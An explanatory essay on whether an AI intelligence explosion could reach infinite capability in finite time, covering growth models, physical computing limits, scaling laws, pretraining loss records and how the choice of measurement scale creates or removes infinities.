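Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the work, research approaches machine speed, so the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

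Suppose each round raises A by 10%, the first round takes 26 weeks, and each round is 10% shorter than the last. Without a minimum generation time, A would become infinite after exactly five years. If no round can take less than a week, rounds reach that minimum after about 4.8 years, when A is 19 times its starting value. A then grows by 10% a week until some ceiling slows it down. At that rate, it is 45 times its starting value at the five-year mark and about 6,400 times a year later.

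The equation in which A becomes infinite would describe most of the first five years well, but would then badly overstate A. The second exponential phase depends on Ord's assumption that each round improves A by a fixed percentage. If each round instead added a fixed amount, A would grow in a straight line once the generation time reached its minimum.

Ord warns that growth that stays finite could still be dangerously fast. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He does not predict that the phases will occur, and in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin he said that recursive self-improvement will probably not start an intelligence explosion.

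### Whether infinite speed would be infinite intelligence

Even if computing speed became infinite, intelligence might not. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that gives the same answer to every input. A perfect player of noughts and crosses already chooses the best move, so more speed cannot produce a better one.

Hutter imagines an agent that interacts with a surrounding world. The effect of faster computers depends on whether they speed up the agent or the world.

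If the agent and its world speed up together, as in Hutter's society of software minds, the agent makes the same decisions as before. If it could observe the outside world, it would see people move more and more slowly, though they would not seem less intelligent. If computing speed became infinite at a finite date, the agent could live through an infinite amount of subjective time before that date, and the outside world would appear to come to a halt.

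If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though Hutter suspects that an agent can achieve only so much by thinking about a limited amount of information. It also has to wait longer, from its own point of view, for new information. A scientist who thinks a million times faster than normal would wait more than 2,700 subjective years for the result of a one-day experiment. Any round of improvement that depended on such an experiment would take at least as long as the experiment itself.

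If the world speeds up but the agent does not, the agent receives more information before each decision. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who reply more quickly. The agent benefits from as much of this information as it has the computing power to use, and the rest is wasted.

The extra computing power could also be used to run more agents at the original speed. No individual agent would become more intelligent, but the larger society might make more inventions per year. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might count as a more intelligent being, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He doubts that a society would keep becoming more intelligent indefinitely as it grows, because larger groups do not clearly make better decisions.

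Some programs use extra computing power to find better answers, especially in well-defined search and planning problems. In more realistic problems that require learning, most of them stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. Hutter's exception is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make optimal decisions in any situation if it had infinite computing power. Even then, the quality of its decisions would reach a maximum, which need not be infinite on any scale.

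### What people outside would see

People watching a virtual society speed up might record events and replay them in slow motion, which for a while would let them distinguish speed from intelligence. In the slowed recording, a mind that was merely running a thousand times faster than normal would look ordinary, but a more intelligent mind would still do things the viewers could not.

Hutter expects this method to fail eventually. The viewers would fall further behind, and then the society would become too fast for their equipment to record. They could still measure coarse physical properties such as heat, but would probably no longer connect what they saw with intelligence. The inhabitants would also have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it.

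The inhabitants could slow down to talk to people outside, but a human brain can absorb information only at a limited rate. Connecting the brain to a computer would not remove this limit. The artificial part could keep getting faster and would eventually do nearly all of the thinking. Hutter concludes that nobody outside could witness a true intelligence singularity.

### Physical limits on computing speed

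Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer, from an outward explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers of a fixed quality. Physics appears to prevent either from becoming infinite in finite time.

Energy sets the limit on an inward explosion. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd derived a similar limit from a theorem that a quantum system with energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a clearly different state. His limit is 4mc²/h, or about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram. To reach it, a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for computation.

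These limits are far away. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. A one-kilogram computer that started at the higher figure could double its speed 115 times before reaching Lloyd's limit.

Yudkowsky's series would run into a different problem about halfway there. After 58 doublings, the next round would have to take about 0.2 billionths of a second. Light travels less than seven centimetres in that time, so a signal could not cross a computer ten centimetres wide before the round ended, and the computer could not complete a research project. A smaller computer would only postpone the problem by a few doublings, because light takes time to cross a computer of any size.

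An outward explosion avoids the limit on computing speed per kilogram by using more matter. However, computers that spread from one planet can't expand faster than light, so after t years they occupy at most a sphere with a radius of about t light-years, whose volume grows as t³. If the matter available in each region is limited, total computing power eventually can't grow faster than t³. In the growth equation, this corresponds to p = 2/3, well below the value needed for an infinity.

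This kind of growth soon becomes slow in percentage terms. Between year 100 and year 200, the volume increases only eightfold. Ord notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so there is plenty of matter to use, but a civilisation would need a long time to reach it. Hutter expects the expansion to end when no unused matter is left within reach.

### Machines that take infinitely many steps

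Mathematicians have nevertheless studied idealised computers that do infinitely many steps in a finite time. A Zeno machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. Hutter notes that some physical theories, considered in isolation, would allow this.

A Zeno machine could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as determining, for every ordinary program, whether it will run forever. The machine could run the program for infinitely many steps in one second and switch on a light if the program stopped, and people could then check the light. But even a Zeno machine could not answer the same question for every program written for Zeno machines.

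It is also unclear what some of these machines would do. If a machine switches a lamp on at every odd step and off at every even one, its rules determine the lamp's state at every moment before the end of the second, but not afterwards, because there is no last step.

The main reason to doubt that anyone could build a Zeno machine is that shorter steps require more energy in less space. By the theorem behind Lloyd's limit, halving the duration of a step doubles the minimum energy it needs. The parts involved must also be closer together, because a signal has less time to travel between them. A rough calculation using Einstein's theory of gravity shows that steps shorter than about 10^−43 seconds would concentrate so much energy that the parts would collapse into a black hole. A Zeno machine would reach this point at around its 143rd step. A computer could still perform far more than 10^43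 operations per second by running them in parallel, but it could not complete an infinite sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before.

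## Compute, efficiency and ideas as inputs to intelligence

Computing power is only an input to intelligence. Even if physics allowed unlimited computing power, intelligence would become infinite only if it grew without bound as computing power increased.

### Three rules for turning compute into ability

Let C be computing power, or "compute", relative to today's level, and let S be a score of ability. Consider three simple rules:

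- Proportional: S = C.
- Logarithmic: S = log₁₀ C, so each tenfold increase in compute adds one point.
- Saturating: S = 1 − C^(−a), where a is a positive constant. If a is 0.1, each tenfold increase closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to 1.

| Compute, C | Proportional | Logarithmic | Saturating (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.50 |
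| 1 million | 1 million | 6 | 0.75 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 | 0.90 |
| unlimited | infinite | infinite | 1 |

If compute grows tenfold every year, the proportional score grows exponentially, the logarithmic score gains one point a year, and the saturating score approaches 1.

Now suppose that compute follows 10/(10 − t) and becomes infinite after ten years. The logarithmic score also becomes infinite then, but it is only 1 after nine years and 8.5 with one second left. The saturating score is 0.86 with one second left and reaches 1 after ten years. If a were 1 instead of 0.1, the saturating score would be exactly t/10, so it would rise in a straight line to 1 as compute went to infinity.

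Genewein and colleagues leave open whether frontier AI will follow the first rule or the second. They also note that empirical scaling laws, which predict an AI system's performance from compute, eventually level off, as the saturating rule does.

### Effective compute

Developers can get better results from the same hardware by using better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, it is as if the developer had three times as many chips. "Effective compute" counts gains from both hardware and algorithms.

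Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Each of the three factors is uncertain, and comparing systems across many benchmarks gives a gain from algorithms of about sixfold a year.

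Efficiency in this sense is always measured at a fixed level of performance. One of the threefold estimates comes from the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, on a standard test. If this efficiency became infinite, matching AlexNet would take no compute, but we still wouldn't know how much better than AlexNet a program could become.

Some of the gain may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. These runs were tiny compared with those at leading companies, where the split may differ.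 The split matters because AI systems could filter and clean data, but broader collections also depend on how much people have written.

### The economist's stock of ideas

Many recent models of self-improving AI borrow the economists' notion of knowledge. Ord traces their central equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995:

dA/dt = d L^m A^(1−b)

Here A is the stock of ideas (an index of productivity), L is the amount of research labour, and the constant d sets how productive each researcher is.

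The exponent m is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If m is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same idea or spend time coordinating. The exponent b is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If b is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

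With a fixed number of researchers, A therefore grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the roughly steady growth of modern economies to exponential growth in the population, and so in the number of researchers. In the long run, the percentage growth rate of A is m/b times that of L. If m = 0.6, b = 0.4 and the research workforce grows by 4% a year, A grows by 6% a year. Nothing in this version becomes infinite at a finite date.

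### When AI systems do the research

The feedback becomes much stronger if AI systems supply the research labour. Let A now be the computational efficiency of an AI system that does research as well as a person. A data centre that runs 10,000 such AI workers can run 20,000 once each needs half as much compute. The amount of research labour is then compute times efficiency:

L = C A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

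dA/dt = d C^m A^(1+m−b)

If C stays fixed, d C^m is constant and the equation becomes the growth equation with p = 1 + m − b. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date if m is greater than b, which means the gain from extra workers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose the combined constant d C^m is 0.5 a year and A starts at 1. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.4, p is 1.2 and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^5, which becomes infinite after ten years. With m = 0.4 and b = 0.6, p is 0.8 and the solution is A = (1 + 0.1t)^5, which is finite at every date.

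| Year | m = 0.6, b = 0.4 | m = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 25 |
| 10 | infinite | 32 |
| 20 | no value | 243 |

After a year the two cases differ by only about 5%, so early data would have to be very good to distinguish them.

Ord justifies keeping C fixed by assuming that, during a future intelligence explosion, self-reinforcing gains in efficiency would be much faster than the growth of compute. At present, compute is growing faster than efficiency. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, hardware and spending together multiply compute by 3.75 a year, while algorithms contribute a factor of three.

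Growing compute would speed up the second case considerably, but efficiency would still be finite at every date. With m = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the percentage growth rate of A settles at twice that of C, so if compute doubled every year, efficiency would eventually quadruple every year.

### What would become infinite in this model

In the first example, A is the number of equally good AI workers that a fixed amount of compute can run. If A became infinite, one data centre could run infinitely many workers, but none would be more intelligent than at the start.

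Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, "more precisely, a labour explosion". Using efficiency avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence, since engineers can measure how much compute a given task takes. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI workers could also spend some time making their successors more intelligent. The best strategy would presumably combine improvements in efficiency and intelligence.

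Choosing this quantity also makes an infinity easier to rule out. A becomes infinite only if the compute needed for a worker falls to zero. Suppose a worker initially needs 10^15 operations per second, the lower of the estimates Hutter cites for a human brain. In the first example, A reaches a trillion about two weeks before the end of year ten, when each worker would have to do the same research with 1,000 operations per second. Research must require some minimum amount of computation, so A has a ceiling, though nobody knows where it is.

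### What the estimates of feedback look like

Economists first studied this kind of feedback in human populations. Ord recounts that in 1993 Michael Kremer examined population growth over the past million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Kremer's equations produced hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. A larger population (L) had more ideas, which improved technology (A), and better technology supported a larger population.

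The link broke when richer people began to have fewer children, as seen in world population figures since the 1960s. AI labour does not have this weakness, because a company can turn an efficiency gain into more workers by running extra copies.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied growth theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They distinguished two kinds of explosion. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Automating the production of ideas can lead to the second kind in their equations. However, they stressed that an essential task that is hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do everything else extremely well.

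In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether the feedback in AI software is strong enough for growth to accelerate. In their framework, the answer depends on the ratio m/b, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Growth accelerates if m/b is above 1. They judged from past efficiency gains in several areas of software that m/b could well be above 1.

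In a follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used 1.2 as their central value for the ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Whether and when A becomes infinite depends on where the ratio falls in this range. If m is 0.6 and the combined constant is again 0.5 a year, then with a ratio of 0.4, A never becomes infinite and is below 7 after ten years. A ratio of 1.2 gives p = 1.1, and A becomes infinite after 20 years. A ratio of 3.6 gives p = 1.43, and A becomes infinite after 4.6 years.

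Davidson and Houlden do not expect software to reach infinity, since their model limits how far it can improve. They put this limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. In the worked example with p = 1.2, A passes the low end of that range about eight months before the equation reaches infinity, and the high end about two days before.

A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues follows the same approach. As Ord describes it, AI in the model can do research and development as well as people can, and A is again computational efficiency. Another estimate above the threshold is p = 1.39, which Li and colleagues took from Chan and colleagues and used for illustration.

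All estimates of this kind infer m and b from periods when people did the research and compute was growing quickly. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, researchers will mistakenly credit it to research labour and overestimate what labour could achieve alone.

### Whether compute for experiments is a bottleneck

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need compute. AI workers filling a data centre could generate a million proposals for better training methods, but they would still have to train models to find out which ones work.

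The effect on the growth exponent p can be large. In the example with m = 0.6 and b = 0.4, A becomes infinite after ten years. If research instead needs workers and experiments in fixed proportions, and the available experiments are already in full use, more workers add nothing. The exponent then falls to 0.6, and A is about 16 after ten years.

In an intermediate case, workers and experiments matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Extra workers then contribute 0.3 to the exponent on A instead of 0.6, so p is 0.9. A reaches about 58 after ten years and never becomes infinite. For A to become infinite in finite time, workers would have to account for more than two-thirds of the combined research input.

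More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If A doubles, the same hardware can train twice as many models of a given quality. If the compute needed for every useful experiment fell in this way, the number of experiments would rise in proportion to the number of workers, and p would return to 1.2.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest current models. Efficiency gains do not reduce the compute such experiments need, because developers use those gains to train better models with the same compute or more. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, both with and without this assumption about experiment size. In their baseline analysis, which did not make the assumption, labour could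 easily replace compute. When they instead measured research compute relative to the size of frontier models, the same data showed that the two were strong complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

Some algorithms also give large efficiency gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate that compares old and new algorithms at the larger scale would count the whole fourfold gain as software progress, even though researchers limited to the smaller scale could not have obtained it.

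Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion from software alone, but thinks the effect is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. At that rate it rises by only about 40% in three months, so each comparison would include little benefit from greater scale. Davidson's argument depends on a guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

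### Pretraining loss and its floor

The relationship between compute and performance is best measured for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard measure of error is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 50%, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gets 10%, the loss is 2.3. The loss for a text that the model did not see in training is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better.

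Loss cannot fall below zero, because no probability exceeds 100%. In practice its floor is higher. Even a perfect predictor could not know which food a stranger was about to name. Scaling laws therefore usually have the form

loss = E + k C^(−a)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. This is the saturating rule again, with the score turned upside down. As compute goes to infinity, the second term disappears and the loss approaches E.

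In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with separate terms for N, the number of adjustable parameters in a model, and D, the number of tokens it learns from:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94 under the formula. Making both numbers ten times as large would take about a hundred times as much compute and lower the loss to 1.81. An infinitely large model with infinite data would still have a loss of 1.69.

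A floor is hard to estimate from models whose loss is well above it. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* and obtained a floor of 1.82 from a better fit. By that estimate, the hundredfold increase in the example could not bring the loss down to 1.81.

### OpenAI's record of falling loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training better predictors, or equivalently better compressors of data, is the key to understanding progress in AI. He wants developers to compare their losses and use them to set shared safety limits.

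The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same text from OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These figures are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the floor of 1.69 does not apply.

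The differences look small when converted back into probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99. The probability would be 40% for a loss of 0.91, 47% for 0.76 and 50% for 0.69.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

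If a scaling law holds and compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the gap between the loss and its floor should shrink by a fixed percentage each year, so the loss should fall by less each year. For such an acceleration to occur, something must have changed, such as the growth rate of compute, the quality of the algorithms or data, or the reliability of the measurements.

The acceleration also can't last. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to zero in just under five years, and the decline would have to slow before then because the floor for code is presumably above zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor among the problems with basing limits on loss.

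One possible cause is AI systems speeding up the research, but the loss record is not enough to establish this. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for the more ordinary explanation that delayed progress arrived in a few months, helped by compute that OpenAI had not yet used for larger runs. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

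Part of the pattern may come from how it was measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen code to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the average loss per token even if a model predicts the text equally well.

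Anthropic released its own curve two weeks later. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### How ability can rise while loss stays the same

Loss measures only what a model has gained from pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. According to Techkoll's summary of his account, large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

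AI models can become more capable with little change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, even though the newer model was far more capable.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models that anyone can download improve when pretraining loss stays the same. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far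 from certain, a permanent cap on pretraining progress would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster around early 2026, but METR found no break at that time in the Epoch index or in its own capability index. According to Techkoll, METR researchers proposed in December that such mismatches arise because models differ in how effectively they use additional output, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark results when loss barely moves, and the balance between these improvements and reductions in loss has varied over time.

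Unlimited compute for pretraining would reduce a model's loss only to a finite minimum. How capable the model could then become would still depend on its later training and on how long it could think, so the minimum loss does not set a limit on ability.

But loss can rise to infinity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. The model could still be better than its rivals at almost everything people want it to do.

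## How the choice of scale creates or removes an infinity

The same progress can be finite on one scale and infinite on another. Hutter illustrates this with chess. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. No computer can do this in practice, but programs can get closer and closer to perfect play.

Hutter gives perfect play a strength of 1 and imagines that the best program at time t has strength t. Strength then grows at a constant rate and reaches 1 at t = 1. Replacing each program's strength I with 1/(1 − I) keeps all programs in the same order, but the best program's strength at time t becomes 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1.

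Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the scale that ends at 1 more plausible, because a program with strength t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one with strength t. A program that plays perfectly is also just 1,000 times as intelligent as one with strength 0.001, not infinitely more.

This argument is circular as it stands. It assumes that differences and ratios on Hutter's preferred scale are meaningful, and someone who preferred 1/(1 − I) could assume the same about that scale. A rise in I from 0.998 to 0.999 would then double a program's strength from 500 to 1,000.

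Chess supports his conclusion better. If I is the chance that a program gets any given move right, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake, which is also a sensible thing to measure.

| Chance of a correct move, I | Moves per mistake, 1/(1 − I) | Chance of 40 moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
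| 1 | infinite | 100% |

The last step makes the number of moves per mistake infinite, but it makes a flawless game only 0.4 percentage points more likely. Because chess games end, making rare mistakes even rarer hardly changes the results. Moves per mistake would matter more in a game that could go on indefinitely. The scale that ends at 1 can also mislead, because the step from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small but takes flawless games from rare to usual.

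### Rankings, numbers and Elo ratings

An ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, records only which of two things ranks higher. On a cardinal scale, such as time in seconds, the sizes of differences or ratios are also meaningful.

Researchers disagree about what a measure of intelligence should capture. François Chollet, for example, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Ord points out a second problem, which he thinks far fewer people recognise. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what number to give each rank.

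A ranking of systems can show whether a best possible one exists, but not whether it is infinitely intelligent. Depending on the scale, a best system could score 1 or infinity, and if every system has a better one, the scores could rise without limit or approach 1.

Chess ratings show how much depends on the choice of scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player three times as strong as their opponent wins, on average, three games for every loss. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

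Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 Elo points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in strength, and it levels off when measured by results. The growth exponent p is 0 for the Elo lead and 1 for strength. Ord complains that papers contrast chess with other fields by describing its progress as merely linear, when they could equally call it exponential.

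A perfect chess player might not have an infinite Elo rating. If an opponent draws one game in fifty against perfect play and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 99% of the points, counting a draw as half a win, and leads by only about 800 Elo points. The same player's number of moves per mistake would be infinite, because it never makes a mistake.

### Measures that reach infinity on the same date

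The choice of scale affects whether growth is exponential, but it has much less effect on whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Strength and Elo rating are similar in this sense, as are any quantity A and its logarithm. If A passes every finite level before some date, log A does too.

The blow-up condition adds up the time A spends at each level. A new scale relabels the levels but doesn't change these times, so the date stays the same. The following table shows this for B = log A, leaving out constants.

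| Speed of growth of A | Speed of growth of B = log A | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No |
| A log A | B | No |
| A (log A)² | B² | Yes |
| A² | e^B | Yes |

Ord concludes that someone looking for signs of an infinity can use either a measure or its logarithm. The same is true when improvement comes in rounds, because his theorem requires only that the gains in A add up without limit.

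### When one measure becomes infinite and the other does not

Ord's result does not apply if the unlimited range of one measure fits into a finite range of the other, as it does for Hutter's two chess scales. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine works before something goes wrong. If this time becomes infinite for an AI system, its percentage of correct answers reaches 100%, which is rare but not paradoxical.

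A narrow measure can also become infinite while a broader one stays finite. Ord gives effective compute as a possible example. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited effective compute, a system might master all such tasks and still do badly at work that nobody knows how to score automatically. The infinity would then occur when AI had effectively solved one kind of problem, though people might still be better at others.

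To describe such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from Schwarzschild's choice of coordinates and disappears in others. They call it a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre remains under any change of coordinates and is called an essential singularity. In Ord's terms, an infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity.

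The analogy with black holes is incomplete, because physicists can calculate measures of curvature that have the same value in all coordinates. These stay finite at the horizon and become infinite at the centre. Nobody has an equivalent for intelligence, and a suitable scale can remove any infinity. For example, if a measure of intelligence is A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years, it becomes infinite after ten years. On the scale A/(1 + A), the same growth is 10/(20 − t), which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1 over those ten years.

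It therefore matters whether the original units mean something on their own. If A is the number of AI workers a data centre can run, that number passes every limit even if someone expresses A on a different scale. If A is a test score, there may be no reason to prefer the scale on which it goes to infinity.

### A growth test that depends on the scale

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, by Akbar Anbar Jafari and two colleagues, proposes a test that companies and regulators could apply to real data. The test uses the elasticity p, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. If p stays above 1 while no physical limit constrains growth, the result counts as evidence that growth will reach infinity. If p is at most 1, and limits such as electric power separately keep growth in check, the result certifies that growth will not reach infinity.

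The paper's claim that p does not change under "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses" is wrong. Replacing each error score with another that ranks results in the same order can change p.

If dA/dt = A², the elasticity p is 2 at every level of A. For B = log A, the equation becomes dB/dt = e^B and p equals B, so p is 0.5 when A is 1.65, 1 when A is 2.72 and 6.9 when A is 1,000. Engineers who tracked B would find p below 1 until A passed 2.72, even though A and B become infinite on the same date.

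Rescaling the losses is enough to cause this change. For a single benchmark, the framework calculates capability, A, as a constant minus the logarithm of the loss. A rises as the loss falls, so 1/A ranks results in the same order as the loss. If engineers use 1/A in place of the loss, the formula gives log A plus a constant, instead of A.

Other rescalings cause less trouble. Multiplying A by a constant leaves p unchanged. If p is 2, squaring A changes it to 1.5 and taking the square root changes it to 3, so it stays above 1. Adding a constant can change p a lot at first, but the effect fades as A grows. For example, exponential growth has p = 1, but if A starts at 1 and engineers track A − 1 instead, p starts at 0 and gradually approaches 1. This matters for the framework's scale, which sets capability to zero at a reference date.

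That scale also rules out an infinity from the start. It measures how far the loss has fallen relative to its floor, the lowest loss any system could achieve. If the loss is 20% above the floor on the reference date, capability can never exceed log 1.2, or about 0.18. If capability were instead defined as minus the logarithm of the gap between the loss and its floor, it would become infinite when the loss reached the floor, even though the models and their answers would be the same.

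The framework's theorems still hold for any single measure fixed in advance. As a safeguard, Jafari and colleagues recommend estimating p on two separate sets of benchmarks and investigating any disagreement. This could expose some effects of scale, but two sets that shared an unsuitable scale would give the same misleading answer.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI ability, has no upper limit. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how researchers calculate it. They use more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, hire professionals to do most of them, and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI model six times on each task, fit an S-shaped curve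 that relates its success rate to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

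Ord compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. In the simplest version, an AI system has a constant failure rate h per hour of human work, and a single failure ruins the task. The system therefore completes a task of length T with probability e^(−hT), which falls to one half when T = ln 2/h.

| Failure rate per hour | Time horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 hours | 45% |
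| 1% | 69 hours | 92.3% |
| 0.1% | 693 hours | 99.2% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 hours | 99.92% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

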